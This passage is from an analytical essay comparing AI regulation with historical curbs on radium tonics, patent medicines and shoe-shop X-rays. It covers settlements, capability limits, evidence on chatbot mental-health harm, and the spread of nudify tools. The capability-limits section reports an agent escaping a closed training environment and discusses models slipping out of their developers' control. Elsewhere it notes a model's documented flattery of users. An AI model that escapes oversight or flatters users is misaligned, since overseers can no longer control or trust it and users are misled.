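Settlement weakens the argument that lawsuits bring documents into the open. Garcia's lawyers saw messages her son wrote in the minutes before he died, but she told the Senate she could not read them herself because the company called them trade secrets. The January 2026 settlement then removed the prospect of a public trial. Other families can't learn what the company paid or whether it promised to change anything. In 1928 the public at least knew how much each of the five dial painters would receive. The settlement also left Conway's order as one trial judge's early opinion, which other courts may follow or ignore.

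Families have good reasons to settle, including money, privacy and an end to the case. A company facing dozens of claims may also settle to avoid a bad precedent, as U.S. Radium did when it paid Berry for a promise to stay out of later cases. Professional rules in most American states now forbid lawyers to make such a promise. Florida also voids agreements that conceal a public hazard, but a company could argue that a chatbot doesn't fit the definition, which was written with physical dangers in mind.

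Attorneys general are less likely to keep settlement terms secret, because they answer to voters and usually file their settlements in court. They can also insist on changes to a product for everyone who uses it, while a grieving family often has little to bargain with except its own claim. But a state can settle without a trial, and then the company's internal documents may stay sealed.

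## The view that the comparison misleads

Lawsuits, bans and orders against false claims all treat a harmful AI system as a bad product that somebody sold. Some critics think this comparison misleads, for two different reasons. One group believes AI is so broadly useful that comparing it to quack medicine invites needless restriction. The other believes the most serious dangers lie in what highly capable models may do, and that the history of tonics and watch dials teaches nothing about those dangers.

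### The argument from usefulness

The business scholar Amar Bhidé makes the first case for this view in Project Syndicate's *The Boring Truth About AI* (2024). He groups AI with steam engines, aeroplanes, computers, antibiotics and vaccines, which all developed gradually as many people found and solved unexpected problems. He accepts that new technologies bring new risks, but argues that courts, politicians and the police adapt to them. He particularly values judges who decide one case at a time, because they reach practical solutions.

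OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) takes a similar position on regulation. The company wants AI of roughly today's ability to spread everywhere, with "minimal additional regulatory burdens" on most developers and almost all deployments. It expects access to advanced AI to become a basic utility, like electricity or clean water.

The US government has gone further. President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that AI was "almost completely good" (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026). He said its bad elements needed careful management, but that the United States would not allow rules that stifled it. David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", had warned in June that overregulation could cost the country its lead over China, which he put at six to nine months (Moriarty, *Ex-White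 House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, 2026). In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the prospect of a presidential veto to favour light rules over the stricter ones that some new members of Congress want.

The objection has some force, because a useless remedy is easy to give up. About half the secret remedies that chemists analysed in the 1870s contained only harmless or inert ingredients, so their buyers lost little when a brand disappeared. People can lose much more when AI is restricted. A rule that stopped chatbots from discussing symptoms would prevent some false reassurance about moles, but it would also stop chatbots from telling someone with chest pain to go to hospital.

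Bhidé's argument works less well against regulation in general. His examples include some of the most heavily regulated products on sale, since aircraft need certification and new antibiotics and vaccines need approval. Judges deciding one case at a time also ruled for the sellers in *Johnson* and *Raladam* and for the employer in *La Porte*. Bhidé could reply that legislators are part of the adaptation he describes, and Congress eventually corrected the first two rulings. But 56 years passed between the first federal drug law and the requirement to show that drugs work.

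Sacks's argument is about developing AI models, while most of the restrictions in dispute apply to particular uses. Banning therapy chatbots or emotion recognition in schools would take some revenue from AI companies, but it would do little to slow the development of the best American models.

### Limits on capability

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, set out the opposite concern on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They argue that even an AI with exactly the goals its makers intended might escape control if people could no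 longer understand it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). OpenAI says it paused work on its strongest models in September because one of its agents had broken out of a closed training environment.

Each bottle of Radithor could injure only the person who drank it, so the harm grew with Bailey's sales. Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, a research group, points out that the risks of past technologies mostly grew with the amount people built, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone (Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*). Nothing in the histories of patent medicines or radium resembles that danger. If one system could do so much harm, partial compliance would be worth much less. A rule that persuades 95% of shoe shops to give up their X-ray machines removes about 95%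 of the harm. But suppose twenty laboratories could each build a catastrophic model, and each independently has a 95% chance of obeying a rule against it. The chance that all twenty obey is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36%.

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 2 is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely options for the next word fragment, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Developers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1, so small changes in the score can accompany very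 large changes in ability.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, raised two objections on 4 December. Each company calculates its score on its own private code, so nobody can compare scores across companies. The score also leaves out what a model learns after its initial training on text. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but they rate 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan warns that a cap on the initial training alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results and might be more dangerous.

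The 1941 limit for radium workers was 0.1 microcurie. A microcurie meant the same in every factory, and physicists who did not work for the paint companies could measure it. By contrast, Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman name neither a first limit nor anyone to check compliance, and propose no penalty.

Other safeguards are also voluntary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on the same day as OpenAI's proposal. He said Anthropic had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). In September, leading companies had signed an accord with Trump that includes internal and external reviews (Scripps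 News, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Kaplan suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies, which would at least let someone else see the measurements.

A capability limit would also do nothing about harmful uses already on the market. Australia's robodebt scheme ruined lives with software far simpler than ChatGPT. Across its two statements, OpenAI favours few new rules for today's deployments and strict limits for future systems. That approach would leave alone nearly every use that the regulators and plaintiffs are now fighting over. It suits a company facing dozens of claims about its present product, but that doesn't make the concern about future ones less serious.

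### A position between the two

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, criticize both groups. They chart how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously people take the obstacles that slow its effects. Many AI executives score high on the first and low on the second, because they expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Some of the industry's harshest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down, score the same way. People in the opposite corner treat existing professions and rules as fixed and insist that AI fit them.

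The three want to take both seriously. For medicine, they accept that AI may speed up drug discovery and that clinical trials will still take years, and then ask how to make the testing faster. Anyone drawing lessons from the 1962 drug law would benefit from the same approach. The law's requirement for controlled trials removed over a thousand ineffective medicines, but that does not show it is the right test for software that changes every month.

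They also mention resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, and bans on AI legal advice. Such a ban would have removed DoNotPay's oversold "robot lawyer" along with any better one.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that slow human and organisational change will set the pace of AI adoption applies better to hospitals and government departments than to individuals. A teenager can start talking to a companion chatbot within a minute, much as Eben Byers needed only a doctor's suggestion and a supply of bottles to start drinking radium tonic. In a debate published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that criminals can also skip the slow process of adoption. They propose resilience, meaning preparations that limit the damage when safeguards fail. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they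 would not rely on an agreement among a few developers.

### Other histories

AI Impacts looked for precedents in technologies that people held back from despite strong reasons to use them. Korzekwa summarises three case studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger, including one on geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and one on human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

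| Technology | Estimated value at stake | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year in reduced warming, for a cost of $1–10 billion a year | Climate scientists and activists prevented most research |
| Nuclear power | In some countries, tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year | Bans, and safety rules that made American plants about ten times as expensive to build |
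| Human challenge trials | Covid vaccines more than a month earlier | Ethical objections, enforced by review boards |

Korzekwa concludes that social norms can restrain a valuable technology, especially when enforceable rules support them. Scientists have the most influence early on, and limiting use can slow development. Nuclear plants became cheaper as countries built more of them until about 1970, but then costs rose. Regulators tend to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good. He suggests considering review boards for AI like those that approve experiments on people.

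Critics who fear needless restriction can point to the losses in the table, and Korzekwa himself thinks public support for the present nuclear safety rules is badly mistaken. Critics who want limits on capability can point out that restraint held even with trillions of dollars at stake. This second argument is weaker because most of the benefit would have gone to the public and not to any one company, which Korzekwa calls the biggest reason for doubt. That also makes the cases look more like the shoe shops, which had little to lose. AI developers expect to keep much of the value they create, so they will probably resist harder.

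Norms can also change quickly. Papers on geoengineering increased more than twentyfold within two years after the climate scientist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo on the subject in 2006. In May 2025 Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the principle behind its radiation limits, as part of a plan to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050.

*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares AI with persistent chemicals instead and closely examines the order of events. Around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont found that low doses of PFAS, a family of synthetic chemicals, seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company suppressed the evidence, and the chemicals had reached raincoats, food packaging and drinking water before public research caught up. The essay also mentions the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's comparison of AI to asbestos, which was extremely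 useful, hidden everywhere and very hard to remove.

On this comparison, the AI harms to watch for are small ones that accumulate. Hiring software that always ranks certain applicants slightly lower may do as much damage as software that rejects them outright, but the applicants are much less likely to notice. The essay recommends that:

- public bodies and independent researchers invest in ways of measuring harm, so that AI companies do not choose the methods by default;
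- governments keep the scientific question of how large a risk is separate from the political question of how much risk to accept, as a 1983 report by the US National Research Council advised;
- regulators act now on narrow systems, such as hiring tools, instead of waiting for agreement on how to evaluate the most advanced models.

The dispute over radiation shows how much the choice of method can affect an estimate of harm. Suppose a dose of 1,000 units gives one person in ten cancer. If risk falls in proportion to dose, one unit gives cancer to one person in 10,000, or 1,000 people in a population of ten million who each receive it. If there is a threshold below which radiation does no harm, the same dose may cause no cancers at all. The commission has long assumed proportional risk, and Trump's order directs it towards thresholds. The essay objects that the order cited no supporting evidence.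 Data on the radium workers provide some evidence for a threshold, since Rowland found very little bone cancer below 100 microcuries absorbed, but they cannot settle the question for other organs or other kinds of radiation.

Persistent chemicals are a better guide than Radithor to slow, widespread harm, although the dial painters' employer also suppressed an inconvenient report. This comparison has limits too, as the essay acknowledges. The number of chemicals is fairly small and the physics of radiation does not change, whereas a small adjustment to a model can alter how safely it behaves. Restricting what a chatbot writes also raises free-expression questions that restricting industrial chemicals does not.

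### Removing a use and keeping the substance

None of these alternatives answers the argument from usefulness directly, but the original three histories do. The old restrictions ended particular uses and mostly did not ban the substance itself. Hospitals kept using radium to treat tumours after the tonics had gone, and clinics kept their X-ray machines after shoe shops gave theirs up. Doctors still prescribe morphine, which parents once gave to teething babies in medicines with secret formulas. Thalidomide never reached American pharmacies as a sedative, but in 1998 the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women.

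A technology's general usefulness is therefore a poor defence of any particular use. X-rays saved lives in 1950, but that was no reason to expose a child's feet in order to sell shoes. Someone who defends a companion chatbot for 13-year-olds needs evidence about that chatbot and those children, not evidence that other AI systems find tumours. In its statement, OpenAI asks for light rules on "almost all" deployments, which leaves room for such exceptions.

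This reply works best where a harmful use has its own product or contract, as therapy apps, benefit-scoring systems and police facial recognition usually do. A regulator can remove one of these without affecting other uses of AI. The reply works less well for a general chatbot, which may correct a spreadsheet and advise on stopping epilepsy medicine in the same conversation. Radithor and a hospital's radium needles were separate objects with separate sellers. With a chatbot, the developer has to separate good uses from bad ones through training and filters, and every version will block some good answers and let some bad ones through.

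Another difference is that AI improves. Radithor would have been as dangerous in 1950 as in 1930, but a chatbot that fails a fair trial this year may have a successor that passes. A restriction on an AI use therefore needs to let sellers with new evidence apply to have it lifted, as drug law does, or it may outlast the fault that justified it. Unlike radium, a model can also be copied at almost no cost. And all three products were eventually restricted, so we can learn little from them about how often such efforts fail.

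The reply does not address the concern about highly capable models, because there the danger lies in the model itself. If a model could escape its developer's control during training, before anyone used it, banning particular uses would not help. Governments have sometimes controlled a material instead of its uses, as Congress did in 1946 when it gave the Atomic Energy Commission authority over isotopes made in reactors. That is a closer precedent for Altman and Brockman's proposal than anything in medicines law, although the commission was a public agency with legal powers, and the AI developers would for now supervise themselves.

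## Whether AI harm can be traced and a withdrawn use kept out

Restricting a use makes sense only if somebody can show that the use does harm, and it works only if the use stays away afterwards. The five views on AI differ largely because they rest on different guesses about these two points. Radium's harm was easy to trace. Bone cancer is so rare that in someone who has absorbed a lot of radium it is close to a signature disease, one whose presence alone points to a single cause. Radium also stayed in the body, where Harrison Martland could measure it. Suicide, delusions and lost skill are harder to trace to chatbots, because all three were common before chatbots existed and none leaves a residue to measure.

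### The attributable fraction

When an illness has many causes, epidemiologists compare rates. The relative risk (RR) is the rate of an illness among people exposed to something, divided by the rate among otherwise similar people without the exposure. The attributable fraction is the share of the exposed people's illness that the exposure caused:

attributable fraction = (RR − 1) / RR

Suppose that in one year 100 of every 10,000 non-users of a product fall ill, and 120 of every 10,000 users. The relative risk is 1.2, and 20 of the 120 sick users, or 17%, fell ill because of the product, but nobody can tell which 20.

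| Relative risk | Sick users per 10,000 | Made ill by the product | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 120 | 20 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 5 | 500 | 400 | 80% |

For radium, the share of bone cancers attributable to exposure is close to 100%. Among the German patients injected with radium-224 it was at least 98%, since fewer than one of their 56 bone cancers would have been expected without the injections.

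An American civil plaintiff usually has to show a probability above 50% that the defendant caused her injury. If nothing distinguishes her from other sick users, she needs a relative risk above 2. The 1994 edition of the manual on scientific evidence for federal judges gave 2 as the threshold, according to Schachtman Law, a lawyer's blog.

Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) are more flexible in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter of a later edition, because they accept that a plaintiff can strengthen her case by ruling out other causes. If genes account for half of the background cases and she does not carry them, a relative risk just above 1.5 might be enough. At 1.5, the 150 sick users in the table would be 50 with the genes, 50 with other background causes and 50 whom the product made ill. Without the genes, she is one of the last 100, so there is an even chance that the product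 made her ill.

An average can also hide a vulnerable group. The guide quotes a calculation in which an average relative risk of 1.5 combines a fivefold risk for one person in ten with 1.1 times the usual risk for everyone else. The attributable fraction is 80% in the small group and 9% for everyone else. Chatbots could easily work this way, harming a few people who are already close to psychosis and barely affecting the rest. The plaintiffs with the best cases would then lose because of the average risk found in a study of all users.

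### Studies of ordinary users

The largest recent survey found far less than a doubled risk of depression. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people in the spring of 2025. At least moderate symptoms of depression affected 32.0% of daily AI users and 25.9% of the others, a relative risk of about 1.24. After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, daily users had 1.29 times the odds of depression, but odds ratios run higher than relative risks when a condition is this common. Even if AI caused the whole difference between the two groups, the attributable fraction would be 19%, so about four in five of the depressed daily users would have been depressed anyway.

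AI may not have caused any of the depression. The survey questioned people only once, and depressed people may turn to chatbots more. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, another survey of American adults, found that people with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of using AI for mental health support. Perlis and colleagues did find that the link with depression held for personal use but not for work or school, and that social media habits did not explain it. Both of those findings could hold whether AI use leads to depression or depression leads to AI use.

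Randomised trials avoid this problem because chance decides who uses the chatbot. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for fourteen days and the others for one day. Browser software blocked more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group, which means that a random member of that group would be less lonely than a random member of the one-day group about 53% of the time. The fourteen-day group also saw more people in person, but their mood, wider well-being and working hours did not measurably change.

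This result is interesting because 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Some of those who gave it up said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked the chatbot. The effect was still there two weeks later, though only 442 people answered that survey. The participants also knew which group they were in, and people who have just given something up for two weeks may be inclined to report that it did them good.

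*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the dose studies on radium. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of an open-weight model, Llama-3.1-70B, to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Of 3,534 British adults, 2,028 talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and the rest did so once. People initially rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. The warmer versions also left people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

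Attachment peaked with moderately warm models and was lower with the warmest, so a regulator could not assume that more warmth is always worse, as it could with radium. The experiment also shows a benefit of open-weight models, since outsiders could not have altered ChatGPT's internals.

Other trials have found small benefits or nothing:

- *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a well-being app called Flourish. Its users gained in positive emotion and in their sense of belonging, which stayed roughly flat in the comparison group.
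- *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games every day for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships.
- A 2025 trial by Fang and colleagues compared ways of using a chatbot, such as text and voice, but *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out that nobody in it abstained, so it cannot show what chatbot use does compared with none.

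Observational work is less encouraging than the trials. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users over time and found that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. This link may also arise because lonely people are more likely to keep using a companion, so the trials deserve more weight.

The evidence on lost skill is weaker. At four Polish clinics, doctors who were used to AI that highlights growths in the bowel found growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before the clinics introduced it. The comparison was not randomised, and the clinics may have changed in other ways. A patient whose doctor missed a growth could not know whether AI was to blame.

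### Rare and severe harm

The lawsuits concern deaths and breakdowns, which trials with a few hundred or a few thousand volunteers are too small to detect, so researchers have looked for them in medical records. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) describes a search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where clinicians found psychosis linked to chatbot use in 28 of 215,712 mental health patients, or 0.013%. The chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of these cases and rarely set off new ones.

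The search also found 28 patients who had delusions about AI but showed no sign of having used it. A delusion about a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot caused it. The researchers noted that 24 of the 28 chatbot cases came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model with a documented tendency to flatter its users. But chatbot use was growing quickly in those years, and doctors were starting to ask about it, so the timing proves little.

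Aarhus University's *New research* describes a similar search through the records of nearly 54,000 Danish patients, which found harm, mainly worsened delusions. Neuroscience News reports 38 harmful cases, while Fortune (2026) reports 32 records in which a chatbot had eased loneliness. The researchers believe that many harmful cases went unrecorded. Many helpful ones probably did too, since few patients would think to mention them.

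Doctors also have no agreed diagnosis to record. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, calls "AI-associated psychosis" a descriptive term and says current evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. One recent case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, treats the chatbot as one of several interacting factors and not the main one.

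Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, found no research that had followed young users over time to see how chatbots affect their risk of suicide. The existing evidence comes mostly from tests in which adults write messages and grade the replies. In one, researchers posed as a troubled 13-year-old and got harmful content 44% of the time. Chatbots now respond much better to plain statements of suicidal intent but still miss hints spread over several messages, which is how teenagers tend to talk. Such tests show that a chatbot can give a dangerous answer, which is a step towards proving what lawyers call general causation, but they do not show how often real users get one or what happens to them afterwards.

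Surveys of users give a confusing picture. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports that 14.7% of 3,466 American adolescents said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice* reports that 13.1% of 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 had sought such advice from AI, and that 92.7% of those found it helpful. Both could be right, but people often can't judge the quality of advice even after using it, and many buyers of patent medicines would have rated their remedies about as highly.

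OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of distress in a given week. The last column multiplies its percentages by the 800 million weekly users that TechBriefly (2025) reports.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
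| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, and the company warns that its detector raises false alarms. Suppose 1,500 users in a million are planning suicide, and the detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1,200 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake.

The bigger limitation is that OpenAI's count of distressed ChatGPT users doesn't show how many were distressed by ChatGPT. About 5% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in any year, so a service this large would have many of them as users whatever its effects. But the figures do show why the quality of the model's replies matters. Clinicians who compared two models' answers to difficult messages about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer bad replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, though they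 agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

### What chat logs show and who holds them

Martland could measure how much radium a woman carried but not on which days she had swallowed it. A chat log records the date and wording of every exchange, so a reader can see whether a delusion came before or after the chatbot encouraged it. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl in London who arrived at hospital with grandiose delusions and hallucinations. Her parents found thousands of messages going back three months, in which the chatbot had falsely told her that a romantic interest returned her feelings and implied that she had supernatural powers.

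Logs can help a defendant too. In the Raines' case, OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had urged their son more than a hundred times to seek help.

A chat log cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes how Sophie Rottenberg, 29, hid her suicidal thoughts from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. Her log preserves ChatGPT's replies, but we cannot tell from it whether she would otherwise have confided in a person.

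Reading many logs together does not solve this if the logs are chosen only from people who came to harm. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) covers an analysis of delusional users' conversations in which chatbots often reinforced their beliefs. An AI-written database entry on what appears to be the same research, the OECD's *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026), concludes that the conversations led to severe harm. The logs make that plausible, but proving it would require a comparison with similar users whose chatbots did not reinforce their beliefs.

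The company that runs a chatbot holds nearly all the logs. Families usually see only one account, and researchers see what volunteers hand over. The Vanderbilt and Danish teams had to rely on what patients told their doctors. Partnership on AI (2026), a group that drafts guidance for the industry, says that chatbot makers differ in how they detect and respond to distress, and that their methods are often opaque. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny staff that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to review. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) reports the failure of a system meant to warn families. If someone runs an open-weight model at home, the only log, if any, is on that person's computer.

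### Who gains from an answer on tracing

Developers could produce much better evidence about harm from AI than anyone has now. They often release a new version to a random share of users first, so they could compare what later happened to those users and to the rest, with consent and under an outside body's control.

Detecting a small increase in suicide risk takes a very large study. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. By a standard formula, a study with an 80% chance of detecting a relative risk of 1.2 would need roughly 940 deaths, which means following about six million people for a year. Detecting a relative risk of 2 would take only about 300,000 people. No university can recruit six million volunteers, but ChatGPT has more than 600 million users.

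If such a study found a relative risk well above 2, at least for a group that lawyers could identify in advance, the view that the injured should sue would gain the most support. Plaintiffs could then combine the average risk with evidence from their own logs, and would probably win.

A relative risk of about 1.2 would count against that view. In the earlier example, a product with ten million users would make 20,000 of them ill, and none could prove by statistics alone that the product was the cause. Some judges and scholars have suggested paying each claimant in proportion to the probability that it was, but Green and colleagues report that courts had not adopted this for toxic substances. A relative risk that low would strengthen the case for permission or prohibition, because a regulator can act on the total without identifying individual victims.

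Legislators can also presume that an exposure caused an illness. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* suggests that AI policy could learn from the presumptions used in toxic substance cases. Congress used one in 1990 for people who had lived downwind of American nuclear tests. Anyone who had lived in a listed area at the time and later developed a listed cancer could claim a fixed payment without proving that fallout had caused it. That worked because the list of cancers was short and the government could check where people had lived. But a payment to every chatbot user who became depressed would go mostly to people the chatbot had not harmed.

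If large studies found no effect, or a benefit, the argument from usefulness would be stronger. Current trials slightly support it for mood and slightly weaken it for loneliness, and they provide almost no evidence about rare disasters. Policing sellers' claims depends least on what the studies find, because a seller who says a chatbot is safe for teenagers needs evidence, and the claim is open to challenge as long as nobody has run the study.

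### Turning off a hosted model

A withdrawn use is easier to keep out when the model is hosted, meaning it runs on its developer's computers. A willing developer can switch a function off for everyone, as OpenAI did with the flattering update to GPT-4o.

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned the social network X. In late December 2025, X gave users a button that had Grok alter any picture on the site. Many used it to make women who had posted ordinary photographs appear in bikinis or less clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

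Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a time, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation. On 9 January 2026 X limited image generation on the site to paying subscribers, and the number of new images there dropped sharply. Five days later the company said Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Reuters reporters then tested the chatbot with photographs of themselves and their colleagues. It produced sexualised images for 45 of their 55 requests in mid-January and for 29 of 43 later that month, although the reporters had often told it that the person pictured did not consent. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini refused similar requests.

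The withdrawal was partial, and it took threats from several governments within two weeks. Refusing such requests is technically feasible, since xAI's competitors already managed it. Keeping a use out of a hosted model mainly requires making one known company block it and then checking that it has. Reporters did the checking here with a few dozen requests, which is far easier than inspecting a drug factory.

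### Copies that stay in circulation

Withdrawing a program does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. In June 2019 an anonymous programmer released DeepNude, which turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. The programmer withdrew it within days, after a journalist wrote about it, and said the world was not ready for it, but copies were already spreading. In 2020 the security firm Sensity found a service on the messaging app Telegram, apparently using a version of the same software, that had produced fake nudes of more than 100,000 women.

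Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image model, followed the same course on a larger scale. In December 2023 researchers at Stanford reported that its training data had included images of child sexual abuse, and urged websites to stop distributing models built on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The company Runway removed its official copy from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in August 2024. Other users soon posted copies there, and anyone who had saved the file could keep using it.

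Users can also adapt such a model to a particular person. In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 downloadable add-ons for doing this, 96% of them aimed at women. The add-ons had been downloaded almost 15 million times, and making one took as few as twenty pictures of the person.

Radium was so laborious to extract that a government that controlled the refineries could have controlled the supply. Patent medicines are a closer comparison to AI, because anyone with the recipe could mix another batch, but even then each bottle cost money to make.

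### Whether bans cut supply or moved it

Officials have gone after "nudify" services, the websites and apps that make fake nudes to order, in several countries:

- San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of sixteen sites in August 2024. The sites had drawn 200 million visits in six months. By the middle of 2025 ten of them had closed or become unavailable in California.
- Australia's eSafety Commissioner threatened a British company whose services had about 100,000 Australian visitors a month. In November 2025 the company cut off access from Australia, but it did not have to shut down elsewhere.
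- Britain's government said in December 2025 that it would make creating or supplying such tools a crime, and the European Union added its own ban to the AI Act in 2026.

Sites did close, but that does not show that fewer people made fake nudes. Visitors can move to another site, and operators can return under another name, as William Bailey did with radium. Published traffic counts don't help much. The research firm Graphika counted 24 million visitors to 34 services in September 2023, and the publication Indicator found an average of 18.5 million a month across 85 sites in the first half of 2025. The two used different lists and methods, which could explain the apparent fall, and neither counted people who run a model at home.

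In one case, outsiders could see where withdrawn models went. Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. By July, the news site 404 Media had found that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. That is about a seventh of the number the Oxford researchers had counted, so most had not reappeared there. Some of the rest were probably circulating in private.

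Sexual images of children are illegal in most countries, whatever software is used to make them, but people still make them with AI. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces such images, found 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Better searching may explain some of the increase, but not all of it.

Grok, however, is strong evidence that convenience matters. Nudify sites and free software had been available for years by the end of 2025, yet when a large social network, X, offered a free button, users made millions of images within days. Most of those users would presumably never have installed a model or paid a nudify site. If easy access can create that much use, removing it should prevent much of it. The comparison isn't exact, because Grok's images were public and easy to count, while those from other tools are mostly not public.

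Open-weight models defeat a ban mainly when private individuals misuse them unobserved, as with fake nudes or a home-made AI companion. A benefits agency told to stop scoring claimants would not secretly run a downloaded model, or if it did, the claimants' letters would soon reveal it. The same is true of schools that use AI to read pupils' emotions, and largely of hospitals and insurers.

If most abuse depends on easy hosted tools, pressure on a few large companies can achieve a good deal, which suits both those who want prohibitions and those who trust embarrassment and lost customers to change companies' behaviour. If abuse moves readily to copies of the models, a ban on use comes too late, and its supporters would have to argue for checks before developers release a model's files. Those checks would deprive researchers such as Kirk and colleagues of the models they experiment on. Easy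 movement to copies would also support Kapoor and colleagues' case for resilience, which here means removing images quickly and helping victims.

The two remaining views are of little help here. Nudify services generally do what they advertise, so an order against false claims would not apply to them. A victim can sue the boy who made a picture of her if she can identify him, but the site's operator may be anonymous and abroad.

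Bans on nudify tools should be judged by how many people become victims, not by how many websites remain. In a 2025 survey by Thorn, a child-protection charity, about 6% of Americans aged 13 to 20 said that someone had made a fake nude of them. Researchers could repeat the survey every year in places with and without a ban. If the share fell faster where the tools were illegal, the bans would be working, even if some tools could still be downloaded.
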